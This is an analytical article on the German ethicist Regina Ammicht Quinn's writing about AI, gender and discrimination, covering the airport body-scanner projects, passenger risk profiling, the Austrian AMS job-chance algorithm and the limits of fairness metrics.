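# Regina Ammicht Quinn on AI, Discrimination, Gender and Diversity

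## Her ethics of gender and diversity

Regina Ammicht Quinn, born in Stuttgart in 1957, is a German ethicist who worked in Catholic theology before turning to artificial intelligence. The entry *Ammicht Quinn, Regina 1957-* in the theological library catalogue IxTheo describes her as a scholar of German literature, a theologian and an ethicist. Her books include *Von Lissabon bis Auschwitz* ("From Lisbon to Auschwitz"), on the problem of evil, *Glück – der Ernst des Lebens?* (2006), on happiness, and an edited volume on the ethics of security. In 2010 and 2011 she was a voting member of the government of Baden-Württemberg, as state councillor for intercultural and interreligious dialogue and social values. At the University of Tübingen she directed the Centre for Gender and Diversity Research and was speaker of the International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW), where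 she worked on security technology, including body scanners, before working on AI. The IZEW grew out of a 1985 discussion circle. Ammicht Quinn and Potthast write in *Ethik in den Wissenschaften* that it was founded on the idea that new technology calls for public debate and for ethical reflection across disciplines, within the sciences. By January 2024 she was stepping down as speaker, according to the legal scholar Roger Brownsword in her farewell volume, *Bedenkzeiten*.

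Her texts on AI and discrimination are few and short:

- An interview for International Women's Day, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *3 Questions for Regina Ammicht Quinn*, given to a German expert platform on AI of whose steering committee she was a member. It bears no date, but a news item of 12 March 2019, the University of Tübingen's *Why does AI research and development need more women?*, announced it.
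- *Ethics and Statistics*, a talk of 22 February 2021.
- *Artificial intelligence and the role of ethics* (2021), a three-page article in the *Statistical Journal of the IAOS*, a journal of official statistics.
- A written statement of 20 June 2023 in an online debate, Meinungsbarometer.info's *Kennen Algorithmen Geschlechter?* ("Do algorithms know genders?").
- *Data Ethics and Some Gender(ed) Ideas*, a talk at the German Data Science Days of 7–8 March 2024.

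Her newest publications in IxTheo are about care and the digital afterlife industry. Judging by their titles, none is about discrimination by AI, so the 2024 talk is her latest known statement on the subject.

### What ethics is for

Ammicht Quinn describes ethics as translation. In *Ethics and Statistics* she said that ethicists identify the principles, values and processes that a good life and a democratic society depend on, add "the critique of power relations", and carry these over into a digital democratic society. In the 2024 talk she named privacy, autonomy, protection from surveillance, fairness, justice, accessibility and protection from harm among the principles. In the more practical 2023 statement, she wrote that anyone judging a technology needs to know who profits from it, who can object to its use and what new dependencies it may create.

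On this view an ethicist cannot work from principles alone. She told the statisticians in 2021 that ethical judgements are "hybrid" because they combine empirical and normative knowledge. Statisticians have duties inside the profession, such as avoiding biased data, cherry-picked results and the habit of treating "western" perspectives as self-evident, and duties outside it, such as admitting uncertainty and watching how their numbers affect politics. She also used a German pun to describe the limits of measurement. *Vermessen* can mean to measure, to measure wrongly, or to be presumptuous. She said that numbers matter a great deal to how people fare, but that nobody can translate a whole human life into them without denying some of what makes it human.

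She often makes the case for ethics by rejecting a joke by the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who coined the term "risk society". Beck compared ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental plane. She opposed the comparison in the 2021 article, used it as the title of her 2023 statement, and put it on a slide in 2024 with the comment "I disagree." She argues that ethicists ask what progress is and what form it should take, rather than slowing it down.

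That may not answer Beck, whose joke seems to be a complaint about weakness. A bicycle brake has no effect on a jet, so it would not even annoy the pilot. By a risk society Beck meant an age in which the dark sides of progress increasingly dominate public conflict, and the guiding question of his *Politik in der Risikogesellschaft* is how an ecological politics of self-limitation can gain power and prevail. He did not dismiss moral questions, and held that even the most sober expert account of a risk hides political and moral choices. Ammicht Quinn tells statisticians something similar about data.

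Her reply therefore mostly answers a different charge, made by engineers and companies, that ethics is an obstacle. A better definition of progress doesn't answer Beck if the people who control the technology can ignore it. Her calls for regulation do answer Beck's objection. In the 2019 interview she asked for audits, certificates, controls by public authorities and easy ways to appeal against decisions made with AI, and in 2023 she wrote that carrying democratic principles into digital life takes accountability and good regulation. These measures are strong enough to restrain the technology, but their force comes from law, and Beck could have taken that as a concession.

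In *Bedenkzeiten*, Brownsword agrees with Ammicht Quinn that slowing things down for its own sake is not the point. But he argues that a community will want to discuss how quickly it wants to go as well as in what direction, since both law and ethics now lag behind the technologies they are supposed to govern. Her own remarks in 2024 suggest that pace matters to her too. She said that she distrusted the mindset of "move fast and break things", not innovation itself, and wanted a digital future that takes care over what and who could get broken.

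### The essay on trousers and cardinal sins

Ammicht Quinn gives the fullest account of her thinking on gender in *Über Beinkleider und Kardinalsünden* (2021) ("On legwear and cardinal sins"), which has nothing to do with computers. It treats gender and diversity as two concepts for coping with differences between people. Both belong to one field, in which some people may not be "equal" and others may not be "different".

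Ammicht Quinn takes her examples from clothing. On 14 October 1970 the Social Democrat Lenelotte von Bothmer wore a trouser suit to give a speech on school policy in the German parliament. A heckler shouted, her party colleague Carlo Schmid feared for the dignity of the house, and the vice-president, Richard Jaeger, was sure that the dignity of women as such had suffered. Paris, she notes, did not formally drop its 1799 ban on women's trousers until January 2013. In 2016, after the terrorist attack in Nice, many French beaches banned the burkini, a swimsuit that covers the whole body, and Prime Minister Manuel Valls called it part of a project for a counter-society founded on the oppression of women. Around 1800, however, European standards of decency required women to cover themselves in this way. They bathed in long, heavy dresses of wool and cotton, often with weights sewn into the hems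 against wind and waves, and rescuers repeatedly had to save them from drowning. Von Bothmer learned that she was not allowed to be equal, while the women at Nice learned that they were not allowed to be different. Ammicht Quinn argues that in each case other people used a woman's body to establish public order, and that at Nice they also used it to manage religious and ethnic diversity.

Ammicht Quinn uses "gender" to mean a field of inquiry that examines how gender relations appear and take effect where they are built into social and religious contexts. In the 2024 talk she widened the list to "societal, institutional, technical, religious and other contexts", which extends the concept to AI. Her definition covers arrangements, such as a dress code or a database, and how these affect people, but takes no position on anybody's identity.

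She divides the inquiry into three phases that overlap and still coexist. The women's movement of the nineteenth century fought for equality in rights, education, voting and holding office. The movement of the 1970s turned to difference, created spaces for women and wrote women's history for the first time. She considers both approaches necessary and unfinished, but thinks each goes wrong when people make it absolute. Pursuing only equality can shrink to fitting in with things as they are, and pursuing only difference can lead to separate "good" spaces where feminine virtues count for more than claiming rights. In the third phase, gender researchers analyse both problems and ask what value people attach to the difference between the sexes, rather than taking fixed differences for granted.

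That question also casts doubt on the division into two sexes. Ammicht Quinn accepts that egg and sperm are the basis of sexual reproduction and that anatomy, hormones and chromosomes match in most people. For cases where they do not, she quotes the physician Eric Vilain, who told *Nature* that no single biological parameter overrides the others and that it may be best to ask the person. She also acknowledges that this openness deprives some feminists of a clear opposition between women and men, and with it the certainty of being on the side of the oppressed. She sees this loss as a source of the current rifts within feminism.

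In her account, thinking about diversity has developed in the same way. It began with equal opportunity, in the American civil rights movement and in the schooling of migrant workers' children in Germany. Then it stressed difference and the protection of one's own identity. The third step is the idea of a "postmigrant" society, in which immigration continues but the distinction between "us" and "the others" no longer works.

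The cardinal sin of the title links the two histories. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman wrote that, in the eyes of the settled population, migrants commit an unforgivable offence by causing bewilderment, because people cannot understand or categorise them. Ammicht Quinn applies this idea to everyone whose body, desire, identity and social role do not fit together in the expected way. Such people make others notice what they had taken for granted. She uses the sociologist Talcott Parsons's term "latency" for that earlier state, in which cultural patterns keep a society stable because nobody has to think about them. She adds that the pairs involved (white and black, native and foreign, heterosexual and homosexual) are ranked, and that the higher group in each pair needs the lower one to know what it is.

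Ammicht Quinn then puts the question of diversity to "us" rather than to "the others". By "us" she means people who have passports, clean water, civil rights and no nights of bombing to fear, and who take all this for normal. She asks them to practise the virtue of tolerance of ambiguity, which is the ability to bear contradiction and uncertainty without retreating into either-or thinking. The psychologist Else Frenkel-Brunswik worked out the concept in 1950 in research on authoritarian personalities.

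Ammicht Quinn argues that complaints about "cancel culture" serve to keep privilege out of sight. In March 2021 Swiss voters narrowly approved a ban on face coverings, when an estimated 30 to 40 women in the country wore them. She writes that people who talk of rescuing those women need not talk about how the majority excludes Muslims. She also objects to supporters of diversity that company diversity programmes and a trans woman's victory in *Germany's Next Topmodel* may be beginnings, but are superficial. They favour acceptable kinds of difference, one at a time, and quickly turn them into something to sell. She insists that gender and diversity are connected categories of justice.

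The second criticism is stronger. The first describes how a complaint can be used, which does not settle whether it is sound. Someone could oppose the exclusion of Muslims and still think the face veil harms women. Tolerance of ambiguity is similarly limited, because people who bear what confuses them still need a way to tell a confusing practice from an unjust one. She ends by advising readers to criticise whatever prevents justice and to leave alone what merely upsets cherished arrangements. Readers need an account of justice to follow this advice, and the essay mostly assumes one rather than providing it.

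### Why gender stands for more than gender

Ammicht Quinn ended the 2024 talk by claiming that gender questions "are not only about gender". She called them exemplary for questions that arise in any diverse and democratic society, and said one can rethink them as questions about children and the elderly, race, class, ethnicity and disability. The slide gives no further reason, but the essay suggests one: if the inquiry concerns the value people attach to a difference, it can also apply to any other difference to which people attach value.

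She also holds the view known as intersectionality, that disadvantages along several lines combine and need studying together. Questions of gender justice are not about "women" alone, she wrote in the 2023 statement, because disadvantage by gender is tied up with disadvantage by economic status, origin and skin colour. The two ideas are in slight tension, because an exemplary case is one whose lessons carry over to others, while intersectionality holds that a poor black woman's position cannot be understood by adding poverty and race to a white woman's. In the essay she asks whether gender is one subcategory of diversity among many, or whether diversity can be understood only after thinking about gender. "Both are right", she answers, and points out that whether people read a woman's body as white or black, rich or poor, changes how they treat it. That is a defensible starting point for inquiry,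 but it needs care as a method, because some differences create needs that gender does not; a wheelchair user, for example, needs a ramp however highly everyone values wheelchair users.

### The theological background

Her theology shows in her vocabulary of sin and in the subjects she kept returning to. IxTheo lists eight of her publications under sexual ethics and five each under gender and bodiliness. Her papers from 2017 and 2018 deal with gender in Christianity and treat the diversity of lives and identities as a question of purity. In *Bedenkzeiten*, Kerstin Schopp and Maike Weynand take the phrase "body as a project" from her 2005 writing and apply it to girls who groom themselves and wear make-up to win recognition. She was thus interested in who sets the standard for a body before she began her work on machines.

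In *Amoris Laetitia* (2016), Pope Francis stated the main Catholic objection to gender theory, which is that it denies the natural difference and reciprocity of man and woman, and with them the basis of the family. Ammicht Quinn does not address this objection in the essay, but what she says there implies a partial answer. She accepts the biology of reproduction but rejects inferring from a person's organs what that person ought to desire, and from that a fixed order of two kinds of people. A defender of the Church's teaching would reply that the difference between the sexes has a meaning given in creation, before any society puts a value on it. The two sides disagree about that premise, and she offers no argument against it.

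### Three gaps and two labels

In the 2021 article, she focused her account of AI on gaps in representation and the reduction of people to their data. In 2023 she described problems of structure, representation and justice, which she called three "gaps" in 2024. The structural gap is the small share of women and minorities among those who research, build and fund AI. The representation gap is the absence, underrepresentation or misrepresentation of groups in data. The justice gap is AI systems' unfair treatment of people, which engineers usually call bias.

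On the slides, the structural gap is labelled "[Equality]" and the representation gap "[Difference]", the names of the first two phases in the 2021 essay. The connection is an inference, since she does not state it, but her warnings about the two gaps make it plausible. In the essay, the worry about equality was that it can turn into mere fitting in, and in 2023 she wrote that the existing mainstream of the AI field has to change as much as the women and minorities who enter it. The match is looser for difference. The danger in the essay was that a group might wall itself off, whereas with data it is that others count and classify people whom exposure can hurt. The justice gap has no such label. If the parallel holds, it corresponds to the third phase, where the question is what value people, or the systems they build, attach to a difference once they have recorded it.

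## How body scanners and data profiles treat unusual bodies

From October 2007 to December 2010, Ammicht Quinn directed THEBEN, an IZEW project on airport body scanners, with funding from the German research ministry. Its researchers worked alongside five technical projects developing scanners, so they could raise ethical problems while engineers could still change the design. Ammicht Quinn, Rampp and colleagues published the results in *Terahertz-Detektionssysteme* (2011). All five authors signed the report, so its claims are not hers alone.

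### From scan to search

Body scanners use radiation that passes through clothing. The devices in THEBEN worked with terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared light, and others use the neighbouring millimetre waves. A passive scanner only measures radiation that the person emits or reflects from their surroundings, while an active one also directs its own waves at them. Water, metal, plastic and ceramic stop the waves. Because skin contains water, the scan shows the surface of the body and anything on it, including a ceramic knife or plastic explosive that a metal detector would miss.

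This measurement can produce a picture of a seemingly naked person, so manufacturers had software replace the picture with a stick figure. As Hagendorff (2015) explains in *Technikethische Werte im Konflikt*, some programs compare the contrasts in the hidden image with a template of a normal, symmetrical body. If the two do not match, the device raises an alarm and a coloured patch on the figure marks the place. An officer then pats the traveller down, and the traveller has to reveal what caused the alarm.

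According to Ammicht Quinn and colleagues, the automated scanners of the time could mainly detect that something was under the clothes, but could hardly identify it. A urine bag, an incontinence pad, a breast prosthesis or an insulin port could therefore cause the same alarm as an explosive. Hagendorff notes that sweat patches can also cause an alarm, because water absorbs terahertz waves. He adds that the scanners' software used separate male and female templates. A trans traveller whose body did not fit the template in use could set off an alarm while carrying nothing, and might have to disclose their sex against their will.

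Hagendorff says false alarms are frequent and presumes that the follow-up search very rarely finds a weapon. He explains why these alarms happen but gives no rate.

Travellers must stand alone in a body scanner and hold a set posture, which may be hard for a child. Someone who cannot raise their arms without pain may have to reveal a disability that nobody would have noticed at a metal detector. The THEBEN team recognised the importance of these problems during the project and extended its work in 2010 to study them. That July it held a workshop on airport security and the mobility of people with disabilities, according to IZEW's project description, *THEBEN*.

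### The body norm

THEBEN's best-known finding is that scanners work with a "socially produced" norm of the body and register departures from it as possible threats. That wording comes from a leaflet for the successor project, IZEW's *KRETA*. The 2011 report uses the plainer phrase "assumed normality", meaning the assumption that people have nothing under their clothes and nothing to hide. A person with a stoma bag violates this norm. Hagendorff also describes a norm of shape, in which a body has two matching sides and one of two sexes. A person with an asymmetrical body violates that norm.

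An engineer could object that every detector needs a baseline and that this one merely reflects what most passengers look like. The THEBEN authors partly agree, saying that such assumptions are meant to simplify reality, but that problems arise when the device picks out deviations other than those it is meant to detect. Their finding is an interpretation of how the device works, not something they measured.

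The phrase "socially produced" fits the sex templates best. Hagendorff writes that sex-neutral software was possible, but that it cost more and made each scan a few seconds longer. If he is right, the physics did not require two templates, and their use reflected what makers and buyers were willing to pay for. The urine bag is a harder case because the software of the time could hardly distinguish it from a threat, but people still decided who should bear the consequences of that limitation.

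Hagendorff worries most that nobody can argue with a norm once it is built into a machine. In a conversation, people can question each other's ideas of a normal body. At the checkpoint, a traveller can explain that a prosthesis is harmless, but the staff will point to the display and search anyway. He cites a 2014 essay by Ammicht Quinn for the related point that frequent false alarms suggest the technology creates "dangerous" people. The scan does create a suspicion that did not exist before, but "creates" is too strong for the outcome, because most of these travellers presumably board their flights.

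KRETA, which Ammicht Quinn also led, set out to study what this does to people. The team bought a scanner, available in Tübingen from September 2011, and planned psychological experiments with it, along with interviews and observation at an airport. According to the project description, the University of Tübingen's *KRETA*, the team would investigate how the image of an "abnormal" body affects the everyday life of people with unusual bodies and society's idea of what is normal. In IZEW's *Einladung Workshop Sep 2011* (2011), the team invited travellers with prostheses, urine bags or incontinence pads, and people with ambiguous sex characteristics, to discuss early results and work towards criteria for an ethically defensible check. These documents set out KRETA's aims, and Hagendorff's article, written within the project, is an ethical argument rather than a report of its experiments.

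### Security and the stick figure

The argument for body scanners is that metal detectors miss some dangerous items. When the European Commission approved scanners in 2008, Germans debated these "naked scanners" and mostly rejected them. After the attempted bombing of an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, the debate turned to what scanners might have found. Hagendorff adds that scanners make checks faster and require fewer pat-downs than metal detectors. They also help some disabled travellers, whose metal implants no longer set off the alarm.

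The THEBEN team took the technology's stated aims as given and did not test how well scanners find explosives. It noted that a smaller benefit would change the ethical balance.

The stick figure addresses the complaint about nudity, but Ammicht Quinn and colleagues argue that it can make things worse for travellers with hidden disabilities, because it draws attention to the very spot they want to keep private. During the first German field tests, at Hamburg airport, bystanders could also see the figures. The researchers therefore wanted only the responsible officer to see the display and no images to be stored.

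They argue that these travellers should not have to put up with the exposure for the sake of everyone's safety. These groups already face a good deal of discrimination, and a device that cannot distinguish a medical aid from a weapon is not effective enough to justify more. One of their principles is that no minority may bear an undue burden from security measures, even if more people benefit. But it is hard to decide what counts as "undue" without knowing how much safety the scanner adds.

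They propose that people who refuse the scanner be checked with a metal detector and a pat-down instead, ideally with comparable security. They are not quite consistent about who may choose this. In one passage they offer it to people with good reasons to refuse, but in another they write that nobody should have to justify the choice or come under suspicion for making it. Only the second version helps a traveller who wants to keep a stoma secret. Even then, the traveller may only be choosing how it is revealed, because a careful pat-down will find a urine bag too.

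On these conditions, and provided long-term studies show no danger to health, the authors could accept scanners at airports. They ruled them out for public squares and would consider them for schools and trains only if there were a specific threat. Hagendorff is more sceptical and suspects the side effects are a reason not to use scanners at all, though he too ends by asking for an opt-out and better technology.

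In March 2022 the US Transportation Security Administration announced part of that technology, scanner software that does not require staff to select a traveller's sex. This removes the mismatch with a male or female template, but does not by itself help someone with a prosthesis or a urine bag, who needs software that can identify the object. THEBEN had called for research on such software.

### Sorting travellers by data

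A scanner compares a body with a norm, and airlines and airports have also wanted to compare a traveller's data with one. Amir and Kotef, in *In-secure identities*, describe how airports increasingly adopt screening methods meant to eliminate racial profiling, which has come to look both unlawful and ineffective. Data seemed to offer a neutral replacement. Baur-Ahrens, Krüger and colleagues (2015) examined that promise in *How Smart Is “Smart Security”?*, a report from another project at the IZEW. Andreas Baur-Ahrens and Marco Krüger were the main authors and Ammicht Quinn was one of three contributors, so the report is better evidence of her group's thinking than of her own.

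"Smart security" means giving each passenger a risk category and adjusting the check to it. An airline association and an airport association had run a joint project under that name since December 2013. Its supporters argued that passenger numbers would double by 2035, that nobody could screen every traveller for every threat, and that staff should concentrate on risky travellers. They also expected algorithms to be free of human guards' prejudices.

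Baur-Ahrens and colleagues reply that tailored checks need as much personal data as they can get, while a uniform check needs none. A person about whom little is known then becomes a problem for the system. A scanner uses the same template for every passenger, but a data profile derives its norm from patterns across many people. Those patterns shift as new data sources are added, so a traveller cannot know which behaviour will count as unusual next month.

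The authors also warn of a loop in which searching one group more turns up more forbidden items, which then seems to justify searching that group even more. If one in a hundred people in each of two groups carries a forbidden item, and officers search 500 people from the first group and 100 from the second, they will find about five items in the first and one in the second. Analysts could avoid this mistake by comparing the share of searches that succeed, which is the same in both groups. The warning therefore applies to careless use of the numbers, though outsiders could not tell whether the numbers had been misused unless the airport published them.

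A profile can be harder for a suspected person to deal with than a scanner. At the scanner, the traveller knows where on the body the alarm was and can resolve it by showing a bandage. In the opening scene of the 2015 report, neither the passengers nor the security staff know anyone's risk category. One man is refused access to the gate for no visible reason, and he has nothing to show that would clear him. The report says that travellers should be able to appeal and that wrong data should be corrected. If airports need to save money, it favours varying the thoroughness of checks at random, which requires no profile.

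The warning about sorting passengers by risk was mostly about a possible future. The team held eight interviews with eleven people from authorities, airlines, airports, data protection bodies and campaign groups, but no developer of the technology agreed to talk. One interviewee said that Germany had no plans to sort passengers by risk, and another said that the police were not asking for it. The interviews better support a narrower finding, that the industry cared at least as much about cost as about safety. One interviewee said the aim was to keep security at its existing level and save money.

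### Data silhouettes and the limits of numbers

In her 2021 article, Ammicht Quinn gives this problem her own name, "data silhouettes", which she uses where data alone seem to decipher the body, the self and human life. A silhouette shows a person's outline accurately, often well enough to recognise them, but shows nothing inside it. The scanner's stick figure is almost a literal example. It may correctly show an object at the hip, but not that the object is a medical aid or that its owner is ashamed of it.

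Ammicht Quinn borrows a play on the German word *vermessen* from the sociologist Steffen Mau. The word can mean to measure, to measure wrongly, or presumptuous, and these senses help separate what can go wrong here. The scanner may measure correctly, since the urine bag really is there. The software makes a mistake when it classes the bag with weapons. People are presumptuous when they treat the result as all they need to know, and more accurate sensors would not prevent that.

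In the same talk, Ammicht Quinn criticized the idea of "raw" data, quoting the media historian Lisa Gitelman on the myth that data come without a context. She closed by answering the television detective Joe Friday, known for wanting just the facts, with "No. Not just the facts, Sir." Alongside this, she quoted from Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott's oath for financial modellers, which includes a promise to remember that they did not make the world and that it does not satisfy their equations.

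Ammicht Quinn's claim that a whole human life cannot be put into numbers without loss holds up best as a point about judgement. No measurement of people's feelings can settle whether it was right to shame someone for the sake of a faster queue. The claim is harder to defend if it means that some parts of life, such as shame or dignity, cannot be measured, because psychologists do measure shame and well-being, and KRETA itself planned to study how scanners affect the way people feel. If it means only that any set of numbers leaves something out, it is true, but the same is true of a biography or a conversation with a border guard, so it is not an objection to numbers in particular.

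Read this way, it rules out both treating a score as the final judgement on a person and running a checkpoint where nobody may listen to an explanation. It does not settle how much an airport should measure. Security staff need to know whether a passenger has a bomb, but they don't need to understand the passenger's life. A scanner could spare a traveller a search by recognising a urine bag and not raising an alarm, but it would have to record more about the body, or analyse it more closely, than one that only registers "something".

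## How data and scores reproduce inequality

Recording more about a traveller's body might spare that traveller a search, and Ammicht Quinn makes a similar case for recording more about whole groups of people. In her 2023 statement for Meinungsbarometer.info, she wrote that only what can be counted counts for research, funding, support and the recognition of rights. This representation gap, which she finds in medicine, town planning and road safety, disadvantages women and others outside the "mainstream".

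A delivery company's face recognition software failed to recognise a Black driver and locked him out of his work account. In *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) attribute such failures to datasets that contain too few people from marginalised groups.

### Who is missing from the data

Lifelines, a Dutch health study that began in 2006, includes too few people from some groups and describes others inaccurately. It covers 167,729 people in the north of the Netherlands, and researchers use it to train models that predict disease. Non-Western migrants make up 1.3% of the participants, or about 2,200 people, compared with 3.2% of the region's population and nearly 15% of the country's. If they developed cardiovascular disease at the same rate as the other participants (2.4% between the first two rounds), a model would have about 50 cases to learn from. In those two rounds,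 the questionnaire offered only male and female as genders, so nonbinary participants had to either give a wrong answer or leave the question blank and be excluded from any comparison by gender. Lifelines later added more options.

The obvious remedy is to recruit more people from the groups missing from the data. In *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?* (2025), Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman tested when this would help. They trained models on data from people's first examinations to predict who would develop cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes over the next five to eight years. They varied the mix of the training data in small steps, for example from no men to only men, while keeping the number of participants and the share who fell ill constant. They then tested every model on each group separately. If predictions for a group improve as its share of the data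 grows, representation matters for that group.

Models trained mostly on people under 50 were worse at identifying people over 50 who would develop cardiovascular disease. They improved until the older group made up about half of the data, and adding more older people after that made no difference. The models also predicted cardiovascular disease better for one sex than for the other, but changing the balance of the sexes in the data did not change the gap. They predicted diabetes better for people with a higher education, whatever the mix of education levels in the data.

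Ammicht Quinn is therefore right to call for more data to close some gaps, but others must have causes that recruiting more participants would not remove. The study itself had too few non-Western migrants to run the test on ethnicity. Researchers can test whether adding more members of a group would help only if the data already include enough of them.

More data can also hurt the people they describe. Ammicht Quinn calls this the paradox of exposure, in which those who would gain most from being counted are often those whom counting and classifying endanger most. Her examples are migrants, people regarded as "illegal", and trans people, who constantly face the risk of attack. She doesn't explain how the harm would come about, but it is easy to imagine. A city needs to know how many residents lack papers to plan clinics for them, but deportation officers could use a list of their addresses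 to find them. A health survey that records who is trans could show what care is lacking, but would endanger those people if it leaked.

In her 2024 slides, Ammicht Quinn credits the idea to the wrong person. She cites "Eubanks, 105", meaning the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks. But in *Data Feminism for AI* (2024), Klein and D'Ignazio quote almost the same sentence from page 105 of their own book, *Data Feminism* (2020), and write that they named the paradox there.

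"Paradox" may be too strong, because the danger depends on who holds the data and what they are allowed to do with it. A statistical office can publish a total and destroy the names, and a law can forbid hospitals to pass records to the police. But these protections last only as long as governments keep them, and a person filling in a form can't know what the next government will do. Klein and D'Ignazio conclude that researchers should decide before a project begins whether a technical solution is appropriate, and should work with the people affected to consider possible harms.

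Ammicht Quinn also warned in 2023 that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT turn existing data into part of the shared body of knowledge, and that the dominance of "Western" knowledge can make AI a colonial tool. Klein and D'Ignazio's argument that such models favour the most probable output over what is rare gives this some support. But they also describe Indigenous-led researchers in New Zealand training speech recognition to help revive the Māori language.

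### The Austrian employment forecast

In her 2019 interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, Ammicht Quinn used the forecasting system of Austria's public employment service, the AMS, as her example of how AI can entrench gender roles. The service's plentiful data on women recorded, accurately enough, the prejudice and structural disadvantage they face at work. The system uses this record to calculate women's job chances. The resulting lower forecast may bring them poorer help in finding a job and may also damage their view of themselves.

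The system, AMAS, estimated how likely a jobseeker was to find work. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, it used age, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, career history, the regional labour market and the length of unemployment. Some inputs were crude. Education, for instance, had only three levels, the highest being a high-school diploma. AMAS then placed each person in a group with high, medium or low chances. Advisers were to find jobs quickly for the high group and give the medium group intensive support. The low group kept access to 90–95% of support measures, but not to expensive specialist training.

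Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2019) report in *Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?* that being female lowered the score in every case. Having children to care for also lowered it, but only for women. The developers justified this by saying that, statistically, care duties did not reduce men's chances.

Such a deduction matters only if it moves a person into a different group. In an invented example, the service counts a chance above 60% as high and one below 30% as low, and being female takes off four percentage points. A man with a 32% chance is in the medium group, but a woman with the same record has a 28% chance, so she falls into the low group and cannot get the expensive training. A man with a 62% chance is in the high group and gets little beyond quick placement, while a woman with the same record has a 58% chance, so she is in the medium group and gets more help than he does.

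So the deduction doesn't necessarily reduce the support women get, and Ammicht Quinn was right to say only that it "may". Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann object to the rating itself, whether or not women get less support, because it treats women as a uniform group and makes sex a legitimate ground for the state to distinguish between people.

The head of the AMS answered that the algorithm only reflected the disadvantages women face, and that nobody can support a group properly while ignoring the discrimination against it. Critics replied that an algorithm that copies a discriminatory social reality also discriminates.

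The service's defence justifies the forecast but not the spending rule. An agency that knows women have worse chances could respond by giving them more help. Klein and D'Ignazio borrow a comparison from the media theorist Wendy Chun, who points out that climate models show a probable future so that people can change it. The AMS wanted to concentrate its money on the medium group because it expected the greatest effect there. That is a defensible way to spend a limited budget, but the choice of whom to help does not follow from the statistics.

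The spending rule could also have helped the forecast come true. A woman who misses out on training may stay unemployed longer. Since career history and length of unemployment are inputs, her next score would be lower. If the AMS later recalculated the model from cases like hers, being female would look like a bigger handicap. The system never got beyond a pilot, which began at the end of 2018, so this remained a fear.

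In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS, effective January 2021, when the AMS had planned to introduce it nationwide. The authority held that the system lacked a legal basis and made prohibited automated decisions about individuals. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 1 September 2025. It found that advisers always interviewed jobseekers before assessing them, could and sometimes had to depart from the score, and could make corrections that the software could not overwrite.

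The AMS won too late to save the system, which it had to delete along with its data in the autumn of 2020. Its head, Johannes Kopf, put the loss at about €2.5 million and said that the service would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as support for the tool's "continued use", which can only mean that such a tool would be lawful, since this one no longer exists. The authority could still lodge an extraordinary appeal.

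Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann had predicted that the ban on automated decisions in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation would hardly help jobseekers, because a human formally makes the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice widened the ban to cover scores that play a decisive part in what a human then does. The Austrian court held that AMAS scores did not play a decisive part.

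The two lawyers feared that advisers would adopt the score anyway, and that a woman would have to prove it didn't fit her without being able to see what it was based on. The court found no sign of this, given the advisers' training and the checks on their work. A count of how often advisers changed scores in the pilot would be better evidence than the instructions they were given. The case was about data protection, so it did not settle whether it is fair to lower a woman's score because she is a woman.

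### What error rates leave out

If the AMS had deleted sex from its inputs, part-time work could have served as a proxy for it, because a disproportionate share of part-time workers are women. This would fall under the law on indirect discrimination, which covers rules that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group without justification. Ammicht Quinn thinks engineers are poorly equipped to notice it. She considers their research on "fair AI" important, but argues that it relies on definitions of bias that are easy to measure and partly correct, such as unequal error rates on a single variable. She says much of the justice gap involves no hostility to anyone. A system assigns people to a group, such as "woman", "trans", "Black" or a postcode, and assesses each of them by what is probable for that group.

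One such error rate is the false positive rate, which is the number of people a system wrongly flags divided by the number it should not flag. This rate can mislead. In an invented example, a group of 1,000 poor families and a group of 1,000 better-off families each have 50 cases of child neglect. Poor families have more contact with the authorities, so official records contain 40 of their cases but only 20 of those among better-off families.

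A model that matches the records flags 40 poor families and 20 better-off ones. Checked against those records, it has no errors and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. Yet it flags poor families twice as often for the same amount of neglect. It also misses 30 cases among better-off families and 10 among poor ones, so children in better-off families also have reason to complain.

In this example, every poor family that the model flags really does neglect a child. Ammicht Quinn cites Eubanks's harsher charge that child-welfare screening systems are in danger of confusing "parenting while poor with poor parenting". The danger arises because poor children appear far more often than others in the data, which include applications for social assistance, continual outside checks and police records.

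For that to happen, the records must also be wrong about innocent families. Suppose officials took a request for help as a warning sign and wrongly recorded neglect in 19 of the 950 poor families where there was none. The model would also flag those 19. Its actual false positive rate for poor families would be 2%, but the measured rate would still be zero, because the check relies on the same faulty records. Vethman and colleagues cite a real case with a similar flaw, in which an American health-care system used the cost of patients' treatment rather than their needs and so reinforced the under-treatment of Black patients.

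A defender of child-welfare screening could answer, much as the AMS did, that officials who decide without a model use the same records and have their own prejudices, and that ignoring what they know doesn't help a child in danger. This is a reasonable case for comparing the tool with the officials' unaided decisions rather than with perfection. But the comparison needs a measure of harm that doesn't come from the welfare office, such as hospital admissions for injuries. The consequences of a flag also matter, since a visit to offer childcare burdens a family much less than an investigation that may end with the child being taken away.

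Ammicht Quinn somewhat understates what fairness researchers can detect. They can also compare the share of each group that a system flags. In the first version of the invented example, it flags 4% of poor families and 2% of better-off ones. *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing outcomes between groups among the field's usual methods. Other methods check whether similar individuals get similar results, or try to reduce the direct influence of characteristics such as sex.

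The comparison would show a difference between the two groups of families, but not whether poor families neglect their children more or the authorities just watch them more closely. Correcting the difference is also awkward. If a designer made the model flag 30 families in each group, it would have to drop 10 recorded cases among the poor and add 10 better-off families with no record of neglect. This would equalize the flag rates but leave the error rates, measured against the records, unequal. An auditor also has to know who belongs to each group to compare them, which for trans people or people without papers brings back the paradox of exposure.

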